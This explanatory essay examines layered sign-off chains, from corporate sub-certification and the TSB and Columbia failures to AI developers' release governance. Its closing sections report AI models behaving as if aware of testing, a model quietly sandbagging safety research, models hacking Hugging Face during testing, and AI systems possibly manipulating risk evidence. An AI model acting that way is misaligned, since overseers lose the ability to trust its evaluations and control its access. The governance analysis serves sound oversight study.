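*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) answers several excuses of this kind. The excuse that somebody else would have done the same fails because it would clear each person in turn, leaving nobody responsible. Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. It does not excuse a senior official who failed to foresee a particular mistake but should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when people have strong incentives to finish quickly. Thompson also recommends describing the failure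 narrowly. It may be quite clear who had to ask the salesman about returns, even if nobody is responsible for a false annual report as a whole.

#### Does handing over a decision shift the blame?

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people can escape punishment by delegating an unfair choice. They put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points to divide. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to A and B and 1 point each to two receivers. In some versions, A could instead pass the choice to B, who then had to choose. In versions with punishment, one randomly chosen receiver could give up a point to take up to 7 points from the other players.

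When A made the unfair choice, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B made the unfair choice, they took 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Among A players, 56 percent delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17 percent when they could not. Delegating was also the most profitable option, with expected earnings of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for the fair choice and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other students played ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five to 66 percent in the last five, and receivers punished delegators no more than before.

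Receivers still took 1.31 points from an A who had delegated, compared with 0.75 from a B who had stood by while A chose. In another version, A could delegate only to a computerized die with a 40 percent chance of the unfair split. If the die came up unfair, receivers took 2.98 points from A, so delegating to chance shifted much less blame than delegating to a person.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain this pattern by measuring responsibility as the share each player caused of the increase in the probability of an unfair outcome. In one version, A could only choose the fair split or delegate the choice to B. People outside the experiment guessed that 62 percent of A players would delegate and that 39 percent of B players would then be unfair. The initial probability of an unfair split was therefore about 24 percent. Delegating raises it to 39 percent, and B's unfair choice raises it to 100,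 so A caused about a fifth of the increase and B the rest. Across the one-shot versions with punishment, this measure explained 42 percent of the variation in punishment, compared with 21 percent for a measure of outcomes and 29 percent for a measure of intentions.

The experiment did not test sub-certification, and its setup differs in two ways. Player A gave the decision away, whereas a chief executive who collects forms still signs the certification himself, and at Wells Fargo regulators penalized both the chief executive and his subordinate. Player B also shared in the gain, which a contracts manager may not. But if people in companies assign blame as the receivers did, exceptions create a conflict between a manager and her superior. Reporting a doubt hands him the decision, so she has a reason to report it and he has a reason to prefer not to receive it.

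### Building a chain against these failures

Defenders of layered sign-off can reply that all of these failures have known remedies. A company can give each tier separate evidence. The nursing review recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before seeing the first nurse's check. A division head could similarly call two or three customers about their contracts before opening subordinates' forms.

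A company can also ask each tier a different question. The contracts manager might confirm that she asked about side promises, the division head might confirm that he compared returns with earlier quarters, and the controller might confirm that she looked for the same problem across divisions. A superior can't answer such a question by copying the answer from below, and after a failure it is clear who had to check what. Thompson proposes a similar remedy for the problem of many hands, which is to appoint overseers with precisely defined duties, even though this adds more hands.

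A direct route to the disclosure or audit committee can remedy lost warnings, and individual feedback can remedy loafing. Bunn wanted researchers to use mock attacks on nuclear plants to measure how well guard forces of different sizes perform. Companies could adapt this idea by planting a few harmless errors in draft reports, counting how many each tier finds, and telling the signers their results.

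This reply is more convincing about the chains companies could have than about the ones they do have. Most companies in EY's survey put the same questions to every signer, and few train signers regularly. Gathering separate evidence also takes time, which is scarce when a form is due within days. Thompson points out that overseers need to be both independent and knowledgeable, but they learn much of what they need to know through friendships with the people they oversee. An outsider may therefore be free to object but not know where to look for errors.

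### When a layer adds checking

An extra layer of sign-off adds a check if the signer examines evidence that the layer below did not supply and knows enough to recognise a defect in it. She also needs time to look and the authority to delay the report if she finds a defect, and she should expect someone to find out how well she checked. If she is careful but uses the same evidence as everyone else, she will catch some slips but not the errors in that evidence.

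A tier that meets none of these conditions may still be useful for other reasons, such as keeping a division head informed. But if it only confirms that the forms below it are signed, the company can remove it without losing any checking. If each of four tiers passes on 80 percent of warnings, removing one would raise the chance that a warning reaches the top from 41 to 51 percent.

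## What happened when launches were approved on layered readiness statements?

Some organizations also base the decision to launch a new system on layers of signed statements. The people at the lowest layer sign readiness statements, which attest that a system, team or supplier is ready. These statements are tested sooner than most financial sub-certifications, because launch day shows whether the system works.

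TSB, a British retail bank, and NASA, the US space agency, each approved a launch based on layered readiness statements, and a serious failure followed. They appear here because investigators reconstructed both cases in detail, so, like the enforcement cases, they are weak evidence of how often such chains fail.

### TSB's new computer platform

TSB split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and expected to save money by moving it to a UK version of Sabadell's own platform. TSB hired Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, known as SABIS, to build and run the new platform. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, four of which it considered critical. TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work.

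The fullest account of what followed is the *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. TSB first planned to move most of its operations on November 5, 2017, a date it later called deliberately ambitious and based on very little information. In September it decided it needed a new plan, and nine days later, before that plan existed, it announced that it would move in the first quarter of 2018.

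The new plan soon fell behind too. To save time, TSB ran tests in parallel that it had meant to run in sequence, and dropped a separate phase for repeating earlier tests on the changed software. In February 2018 Sabadell told investors that the move would happen on April 21. TSB maintained throughout that it would not move until it was ready. It had good reason for caution, because returning to Lloyds' systems after the move would be practically impossible.

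On paper, TSB's process was more demanding than many of the sub-certification chains that US companies use. Executives had to answer a grid of questions about the platform, the data, the supplier and their own departments, and put the supporting evidence in an online data room. Each then signed an attestation that their part of the bank was ready, and listed the remaining risks. The risk and internal audit departments added their own opinions. The board received all this in a 972-page memo that recommended going ahead.

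The 12 attestations were identical except for one paragraph, in which Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, also had to vouch for SABIS. He had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company until he joined TSB in October 2015. The PRA mentions this history but does not list it among his failings. A supplier's former head may know where to look for problems, but he may also find it easier to take his old colleagues' word.

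### How confidence became readiness

On April 4, 2018, SABIS asked its four critical subcontractors to confirm that they were ready, and three did so by the next day. On April 5, SABIS wrote to Abarca in answer to a request for "comfort" about the platform's performance. SABIS acknowledged that some tests remained but said it felt "comfortable" they would reveal no cause for concern. It reported that three subcontractors were "confident that their infrastructure is fit for purpose" and that it expected no difficulty with the fourth, which confirmed on April 10.

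The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* to Abarca (2023) describes the letter and the subcontractors' confirmations as, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations". All but one of these documents came with tasks or tests still outstanding.

In an attestation dated April 17, Abarca wrote that SABIS "is prepared" and had confirmed that it "will have performed its obligations" by the launch. He ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board met the next day to consider the launch.

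| Tier | What it knew | What it passed up |
|---|---|---|
| Critical subcontractors | The state of their own systems, including unfinished work | Confirmations to SABIS, most of them with caveats |
| SABIS | The subcontractors' replies, its own test results and the tests still to come | A letter that summarized the replies without attaching them |
| Abarca | SABIS's letter, the unfinished tests and the trouble with services already running on the platform | One paragraph saying that SABIS was prepared |
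| Board | The paragraph, the rest of the memo and a list of unfinished functions | Approval to start the move, subject to resolving the remaining issues |

The board papers did not include SABIS's letter. It was in the data room, so Abarca had not hidden it, but the directors relied on his paragraph instead. That paragraph did not show that SABIS had written the letter 12 days earlier, before its tests were complete, or that SABIS's confidence rested partly on other companies' assurances. TSB had not received those assurances. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how banks treat customers, notes that SABIS's letter referred to the assurances but did not attach them.

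The wording also became more certain as it passed up the chain. SABIS had said it expected to find no problems, but Abarca opened his paragraph by saying that SABIS was prepared. A forecast is a particularly weak readiness statement because nothing can prove it wrong on the day someone signs it and, like any statement of belief, it can be honest and still mistaken. Abarca could have made the difference clear by writing that SABIS expected to be ready and that he had not seen the subcontractors' confirmations.

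He had reasons to ask for more. TSB had already moved a few services to the new platform, including its mobile app and cash machines, and each had run into problems. An October 2017 report that Abarca helped write found that testing had missed some defects and that recovery had been too slow. By February 2018 SABIS's arrangements for supervising its subcontractors still did not comply with TSB's policy, and SABIS asked to borrow an experienced TSB employee to get the basics done in time. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could deliver the whole move.

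The board also had some of this information. In October 2017 the chief risk officer warned it in a monthly report that TSB still could not understand its exposure to SABIS and the subcontractors. Without the missing letter, the directors lacked useful detail, but they still had some reason for doubt.

### The test that nobody ran

News that TSB had dropped an important test also failed to travel up its chain. The new platform used two data centres that were supposed to share customers' requests, and TSB had planned to test them together under heavy load. According to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*, SABIS recommended testing only one, to avoid interrupting cash machine services. The PRA puts the likely interruption at three to four hours.

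On February 28 TSB's testing committee considered SABIS's proposal to test only one centre, and at first decided to test both. TSB later accepted the proposal informally, without recording the decision or referring it to a more senior committee. Its IT staff saw no risk because they assumed that SABIS and its suppliers had set up both centres the same way, and reasoned that if one could handle the load, two easily could.

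After the launch, configuration errors sent some customers' requests to a different data centre from the one where they had logged in. The second centre did not recognize their sessions, so they received messages that their sessions had expired. The PRA says only that TSB lost an opportunity to find some of these faults, but the Financial Conduct Authority considers it likely that the two-centre test would have found the problem.

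On the afternoon of April 17, TSB circulated a 65-page report on its load and performance tests. The report stated that testers had used one data centre and presented this as reassuring, on the grounds that the full system should perform better. A two-page summary, sent to the executives at 5:19 p.m., did not explicitly mention that the full system had not been tested. Neither document described any risk in omitting that test. The executives relied on the summary when they completed their attestations, so a dozen signatures added little independent checking on this point.

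Until February, TSB's plan was for each executive to attest that the tests met their department's requirements. The executives then agreed that the IT department would state which requirements it had tested, while they signed off only on the requirements themselves. This was partly sensible, because a head of marketing may be unable to judge a load test, but it made many signatures depend on one department. The PRA found no sign that anyone had explicitly told the board.

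The missing test also complicates the criticism of SABIS's letter. If SABIS had written again on April 17 to say that it had completed its remaining tests, that would have been a statement of fact, and apparently a true one, since those tests ended that day. But it would not have revealed a fault that the tests could not detect. A more useful letter would have listed each test and the conditions in which SABIS ran it, so that readers could notice what was missing.

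### Why the other checks did not stop the launch

TSB's risk department stopped its regular oversight of the project on April 8, about two weeks before the move. The executive committee had asked it to stop because staff were short of time and new recommendations would have come too late to carry out. The department could still comment, but it does not appear to have done so before giving its final opinion on April 17. In that opinion, it supported the launch and noted "limited coverage" of several areas, including load testing. The PRA found no sign that the board had specifically discussed this limitation.

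Internal audit also gave up a safeguard in February, when it closed its request for evidence that SABIS was keeping accurate records of how it had configured the system. Senior people in the IT department thought this was premature. One wrote in an email, "I'll stay quiet with audit", but urged colleagues to keep pressing for the information. The writer apparently wanted to solve the problem, but staying quiet left internal audit with a more favourable picture than the IT department had.

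On April 10 the board decided to give up TSB's right to a separate copy of Lloyds' platform, the bank's main alternative to the new platform. None of the executives' twelve attestations was complete, and the directors did not question this. When the board met again on April 18, the executives had completed eight and promised the other four later that day. The board approved the next step subject to resolving the remaining issues, and a subcommittee gave the go-ahead on April 19. By then the executives had little room to reach a different conclusion without upsetting a schedule everyone else was already following.

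Warnings also came from outside the chain. The PRA told TSB on April 4 and April 13 that it was concerned about the number of essential functions still unfinished. The board discussed these concerns and was satisfied with the answers. The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB hired to review the failure, later concluded that neither the platform nor SABIS had been ready. The firm also found that the directors had asked pertinent questions but had not put "certain additional common sense challenges" to the executives, according to Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds*.

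Williams (2019), in *TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown*, reports that the review also criticized the bank's technology chief for failing to alert management to problems. The chairman, Richard Meddings, said the board disagreed with some of the findings. According to Computer Weekly, IBM, which TSB brought in to help after the launch, had already reported seeing no evidence of "a rigorous set of go-live criteria". TSB had a grid full of questions, but it could answer them all without deciding in advance which results would stop the launch.

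### The harm and the fines

TSB moved its customers' data successfully over the weekend of April 20 to 22, but the platform began to fail almost immediately. Customers who could not use the website or app called the bank or went to branches, where other faults slowed the staff. The problems affected all 550 branches, and TSB did not return to normal operation until December 10, 2018. *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019) reports that up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some of them for several weeks, and puts the cost to TSB at £330 million, including compensation and fraud losses. By April 7, 2019, TSB had received 225,492 complaints about the failure and paid about £32.7 million in redress.

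In December 2022 the two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. According to the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority fined it £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, after a 30 percent discount for settling. TSB (2022) apologized again to its customers in a statement that day. In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, after the same discount.

#### The reasonable-steps standard

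Since March 2016, UK banks have had to assign certain responsibilities to named senior managers. Abarca's included TSB's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules, including its relationship with SABIS. Under Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, managers must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. The US criminal penalties depend on what an officer knew, but the British rule also covers what a manager did to find out.

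The PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. It found that he had not made sure TSB reassessed SABIS after the early problems, had not obtained enough assurance about what SABIS and its critical subcontractors had completed, and had relied on SABIS's letter without sufficient investigation or challenge. The PRA rejected the idea that suitable contracts with the subcontractors were enough. The law firm Freshfields takes the notice to imply that he should have actively challenged SABIS, especially after the early problems.

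The notice does not specify how much checking would have been enough. Abarca could at least have asked for the subcontractors' confirmations, found out whether SABIS had examined them critically, and requested an updated letter before he signed. He could have done all this without rebuilding the platform or repeating every test.

#### What can be said for Abarca

Abarca had played an important part in postponing the first launch date, so he had been willing to delay the project. His staff kept in touch with SABIS after the letter arrived, and SABIS completed the outstanding tests on the day he dated his attestation. The PRA made no finding that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly, and found no evidence that he had profited. It also accepted, in its notice to the bank, that "only a SABIS employee would be able to attest" to the steps SABIS had taken.

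The PRA penalized Abarca for how he had supervised SABIS. In the Bank of England's announcement of the fine, Sam Woods, the PRA's chief executive, said that Abarca's management of the relationship "fell below the standard we expect". A critic of the fine might add that Abarca was easier to blame because his attestation, unlike the others, contained a claim about SABIS. Security chiefs had a similar fear after the SolarWinds suit, that plain speaking would count against them. But Abarca was responsible for supervising SABIS whether or not he signed anything.

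The fine could also be criticized as too small. It was about a tenth of Abarca's income of roughly £777,000 for the year to April 2018, while the failure cost TSB hundreds of millions of pounds. The PRA considered a higher amount unnecessary for deterrence. That seems defensible for a manager it did not accuse of dishonesty, though the public finding against him may well deter other managers more than the fine does.

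### The Space Shuttle's flight readiness review

NASA had the people who signed for a Space Shuttle launch answer questions in a meeting. Project managers and contractors first reviewed the parts they were responsible for, such as the external fuel tank and the booster rockets. About two weeks before a launch, they met senior managers at a Flight Readiness Review, chaired by the head of space flight at NASA headquarters. There, the project managers and contractors presented unresolved problems and explained why they thought it was safe to fly anyway. They then signed the Certification of Flight Readiness, which committed each of them to the claim that their part was ready.

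In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank during the launch of the shuttle Atlantis and dented part of a booster. The foam came from a ramp near the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined NASA's response in its main report, published in August 2003. Managers had formally classed earlier known foam losses from the ramp as in-flight anomalies, but they did not do so this time. They asked the tank project to find the cause, with a deadline that eventually fell after Columbia's next mission.

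At the readiness review for the flight after Atlantis's, the tank's managers explained the foam loss. They argued that neither the design nor the way workers applied the foam had changed, and that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. They concluded that the tank was safe to fly with no added risk. The reviewers accepted this, and the flight went ahead. The managers had mentioned three known flights with foam loss from the ramp in their presentation, but investigators later identified six up to that point.

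Columbia took off on January 16, 2003. Foam from the same area struck its left wing, and the shuttle broke apart on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. During the flight Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, looked again at the argument from the earlier review and wrote in an email, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". An experienced manager evidently saw the weakness before anyone knew how the mission would end, though the email doesn't prove that other managers had shared her opinion at the review.

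### Letters compared with a meeting

A meeting offers some protection that a chain of letters lacks. Someone who hears that a supplier is "comfortable" can ask which tests remain, and an engineer from another department may notice an omission in the answer. The TSB directors could question Abarca's paragraph, but they had not seen the letter and so could not question its wording. If the people who ran the load tests had presented the results to the board, one of those people might have mentioned the second data centre.

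NASA's review shows the limits of this protection, because senior managers there knew about the foam and still accepted a poor argument for flying with it. They could learn little from earlier flights without disaster about how much damage a piece of foam could do if it was larger or struck a more vulnerable place. SABIS's letter had a similar weakness, because it expressed confidence about tests that were not yet complete.

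Both organizations also let the launch schedule get ahead of the work that was supposed to justify launching. TSB was still testing on the day before its board met, and NASA allowed Columbia to fly before the tank project's explanation of the foam loss was due. Both had deadlines. Sabadell had announced TSB's, and NASA was trying to complete a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, a goal that the investigators believed had influenced managers' decisions. Under that pressure, signing on the existing evidence is easier than asking for another test, because a signer who asks has to defend the delay.

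A meeting can therefore correct an omission if someone present knows about it and is willing to speak. A meeting helps less when everyone has the same incomplete evidence or the same reason to accept it. TSB's directors would have been better placed if they had received SABIS's letter, the subcontractors' confirmations and a list of missing tests while they could still question the people responsible and keep the old platform.

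## What internal statements stand beneath an AI release decision?

TSB's directors could at least read 12 signed attestations before they approved the move to the new platform. Outsiders know much less about the internal statements behind an AI developer's release decision. The largest developers publish safety frameworks that set out who assesses a model's risks, who advises on a release and who approves it, but their published documents do not show whether the managers in between sign anything.

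### Who writes, who advises and who approves

At Anthropic, the main document behind a release is the Risk Report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, requires the report to cover the threats the company considered, its test results and its safeguards, and to explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. Company experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead.

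After making their decision, the two officers must share it, the report and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust need to approve the report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

Sending the comments with the report is a sensible precaution. At TSB, the supplier passed on a summary of its subcontractors' replies without the replies themselves. At Anthropic, a critic's objection should reach the top even if the people who wrote the report disagree with it, although the policy doesn't prevent anyone from shortening it on the way.

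Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with every model, so the report is not a certificate for one release. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish after it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks, so employees may be using the model before the analysis appears.

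OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on how well its protections work. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reviews both, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to release the model. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

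A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets Californian and European rules. Under it, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that reasoning. Listing such conditions would improve many sub-certifications, because readers would know when to stop relying on them. But the framework assigns legal compliance to companies, not to individuals. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code, and the Irish company's directors oversee the risks the code covers.

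Some of this may soon change. OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The same month, Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. An outsider therefore can't be sure who would now answer for the capability tests.

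The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses safety cases, which are structured written arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company may release it generally only after "the appropriate corporate governance function" finds its safety case adequate. That phrase does not identify the person or committee that decides.

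#### Does anyone lower down sign?

None of these procedures includes a form for team leaders to sign, but such forms may exist. A developer could have a private launch checklist that each team leader approves in the company's software.

A written contribution can partly serve as a signature. An expert who drafts the section on biological weapons has told her superiors what her team found. But if 20 people edit that section, it may become unclear which of them is responsible for it, which is Thompson's problem of many hands. A signature would show who is responsible, though it would not improve the findings.

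Developers do require employees to pass on bad news. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI expects managers to escalate concerns promptly. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and choose a recipient who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Staff can therefore send a warning directly past the usual tiers. Unlike a sub-certification, however, a general duty to speak up has no deadline.

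OpenAI has agreed to a more formal kind of statement for outsiders. In November 2026 it announced a pilot in which external assessors would work inside the company. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, will spend four months there. By Apollo's account, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

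This arrangement turns a researcher's remark into a statement the company stands behind. Like the corporate integrity agreements in health care, it also means a refusal can be recorded. But it gives OpenAI some control over what the public hears from its staff, since an assessor who can't find separate proof has to leave the remark out.

### What the law asks of named people

California came close to requiring a personal signature. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to send the state's attorney general an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or a more senior officer. The statement would have had to describe how that officer verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests behind the statement and any third parties the developer relied on.

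In this respect the bill was more demanding than Sarbanes-Oxley, which does not make a chief executive list what he read before certifying. An officer who had looked only at internal attestations would have had to tell the attorney general so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

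SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires no such signature. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The law also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties and the penalties, up to $1 million per violation, fall on the developer. The law does give some help to an employee who might object to a statement that reports no problems, because it protects those who work on critical safety risks from retaliation for reporting serious dangers.

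New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows the Californian law and also appears to place its duties on the company rather than on a signing officer. It sets up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already collects two signatures a year on cybersecurity from banks and insurers. New York could use that requirement as a model for AI.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow it define who oversees severe risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework based on the code, with a section on defining these responsibilities. The code does not require the person who manages a risk to sign for it.

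The most prominent signatures on AI safety so far are on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed it on September 29, 2026. The accord calls for controls on frontier models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive their reports. The executives promised to set up these arrangements, but did not certify that anyone had carried them out or that a particular model was safe.

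The accord has no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to deadlines, which are listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. An auditor could therefore start a month before the company has standards for judging its controls. Illinois requires audits of developers and bills in Congress propose them, but an audit does not by itself require an executive to sign anything.

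### A constructed chain for one release

The hypothetical chain below combines tasks that the frameworks describe with the form of a financial sub-certification chain. No developer is known to use it.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on a Thursday. On the Monday before, five managers sign statements about their own areas. Each statement records what someone did or found and gives a conclusion based on it.

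| Area | Owner | What the owner can state as fact | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Head of evaluations | The team ran the listed tests on this version and got these results | The tests would have revealed a dangerous ability |
| Safeguards | Head of safeguards | The filters stopped 970 of 1,000 attempts to get forbidden help | Real attackers will not do much better than the testers |
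| Security | Chief information security officer | Only 40 named employees can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | This is enough to stop the thieves who are likely to try |
| Alignment assessment | Head of alignment research | Testers saw no sabotage in 5,000 simulated tasks | The model behaves the same way in real use |
| Outside testing | Manager who works with the testers | The testers had this access on these dates, and their full findings are attached | The access was enough to find serious problems |

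The safety lead reads the five statements, questions the owners and signs a statement that the release complies with the safety framework. The chief executive then approves the release. The safety of the release depends on the conclusions in the fourth column, any of which could be false even if everything in the third column is true. If the safety lead reports only that all five managers have signed, the chief executive cannot tell the facts from the conclusions.

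The signers in this chain each vouch for different work, unlike three reviewers of the same draft. The security chief has no reason to notice a flaw in a biology test, so her signature does not back up the one from the head of evaluations. If each of the five statements has a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is 59 percent (0.9⁵). The chief executive should therefore have less confidence in the whole set than in any one form. One false statement need not lead to harm, though. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the filters may still stop people from using it.

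Exceptions would matter as much here as in a financial chain. Anthropic (2026) describes a problem from the history of its policy that belongs on such a form. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it found that some evaluations had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. A model tested without them may look weaker than it is. Anthropic had disclosed the gap in an internal report on the model's capabilities and thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the model.

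In the hypothetical chain, the head of evaluations would write down which techniques her team had left out and why she thought the results were still reliable. If the safety lead shortened this to "minor limitations in testing", the chief executive would lack the information needed to disagree with the head of evaluations.

### How these statements differ from financial ones

#### The standard is still moving

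A manager who signs for revenue can look up accounting rules that other companies also follow, but an AI evaluator mostly has to use her employer's own scale. Anthropic concedes in its policy that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, along with most of its tiers for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. A manager who signs that a model belongs in the lowest tier is applying a definition that the company expects to change.

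The definitions change quickly. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and one of them revised the threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons. A signed statement that a model "complies with the policy" would mean little without the version number.

Even when a threshold is fixed, whether a model has crossed it can be a matter of opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." A sub-certification on that point would be a statement of belief, which is difficult to prove false.

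Financial statements contain estimates too, such as the allowance for bad debts, so this is partly a difference of degree. But a company eventually learns which customers didn't pay and can compare that with its estimate. A developer whose model never helps anyone build a weapon can't easily tell whether its assessment was right or whether nobody capable tried.

Security is the area closest to finance, because a security chief can sign for compliance with a standard that her employer did not write. OpenAI, for example, has outside assessments of its security under ISO 27001 and SOC 2, established schemes that many other companies use.

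#### The thing described can change after the signature

A model and its safeguards can change between the signature and the release. Financial statements carry less of this risk because a company's sales for March do not change in April, although its accountants may find that they recorded them wrongly. In the constructed example, the head of safeguards signs on Monday, but engineers might loosen a filter on Wednesday because it blocks too many legitimate medical questions. The signed statement would then describe a different version of the filter from the one released to customers.

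Models and their uses can keep changing after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives three examples of what could undermine an earlier judgment that risks are acceptable: further training that changes a model's abilities, new uses or connections to OpenAI's systems, and a serious incident. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that judgment has been undermined. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether an update is necessary. Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards in line with what a Risk Report describes or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report, so readers may learn of a change months after it happened.

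A statement can also go out of date because people learn more. OpenAI at first judged that its Astra model might reach the level of cybersecurity ability it calls Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that by September 1, 2026, after more tests, the company had concluded that Astra did reach that level. A model at that level, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A manager who signed the first assessment would have been honest, but anyone still relying on it in September would have underestimated the model.

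#### Several signatures may rest on one test

Developers use capability tests to decide how strong their protections need to be. If the head of evaluations underestimates what the model can do, the head of safeguards and the security chief may each choose protections suited to a less dangerous model. Both could then truthfully sign that their protections match the assessed level of risk. The safety lead would have three statements that are consistent with each other but all depend on the same mistake.

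The 59 percent figure assumed that the statements fail independently. If several depend on one test, the chance that all are true may be higher, but a failure would be worse. The safeguards could not be relied on to make up for an error in the capability tests, because the developer chose them based on the results of those tests.

Outside testers can reduce this risk if they design their own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or provide more evidence for them. An outsider who repeats the developer's test can catch mistakes in how it was run, but will probably miss the same problems the test misses.

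#### Little time before release

Financial sub-certifiers and AI evaluators are both short of time, but financial sub-certifiers know their deadlines a year ahead and sign for a period that is already over. AI evaluators may still be testing a model while colleagues prepare its launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. A serious finding at that point can delay the launch, but it comes too late to prevent any harm the model did while employees were using or testing it.

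In 2026 OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal testing. Duball relays a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months earlier and that executives had called for faster testing. The emails suggest that pressure for speed can affect the tests on which a statement would rest well before anyone is asked to sign it, though they do not show that any manager signed a false statement.

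Fixed dates can also reduce the quality of the evidence. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It said the delay had let its teams improve their methods, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Evaluators who had signed on time would have been signing for weaker tests, so punctuality alone would have been a poor measure of their diligence. A critic could still object that the company missed its own deadline and then relaxed the rule.

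#### The evidence may not be neutral

Apollo Research warns that some models can recognize when they are being tested, so their behavior in a test may be a poor guide to their behavior in use. Ledgers don't pose this problem, because their figures stay the same whether or not an auditor is looking. The head of alignment research could accurately report that testers saw no sabotage in 5,000 tasks and still be wrong to conclude that the model won't commit sabotage in use.

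Developers also use AI systems to do some of the research. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates a stage at which these systems do much of the work behind risk assessments, and warns that they might then manipulate the evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that a model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, which means an honest signer can be wrong.

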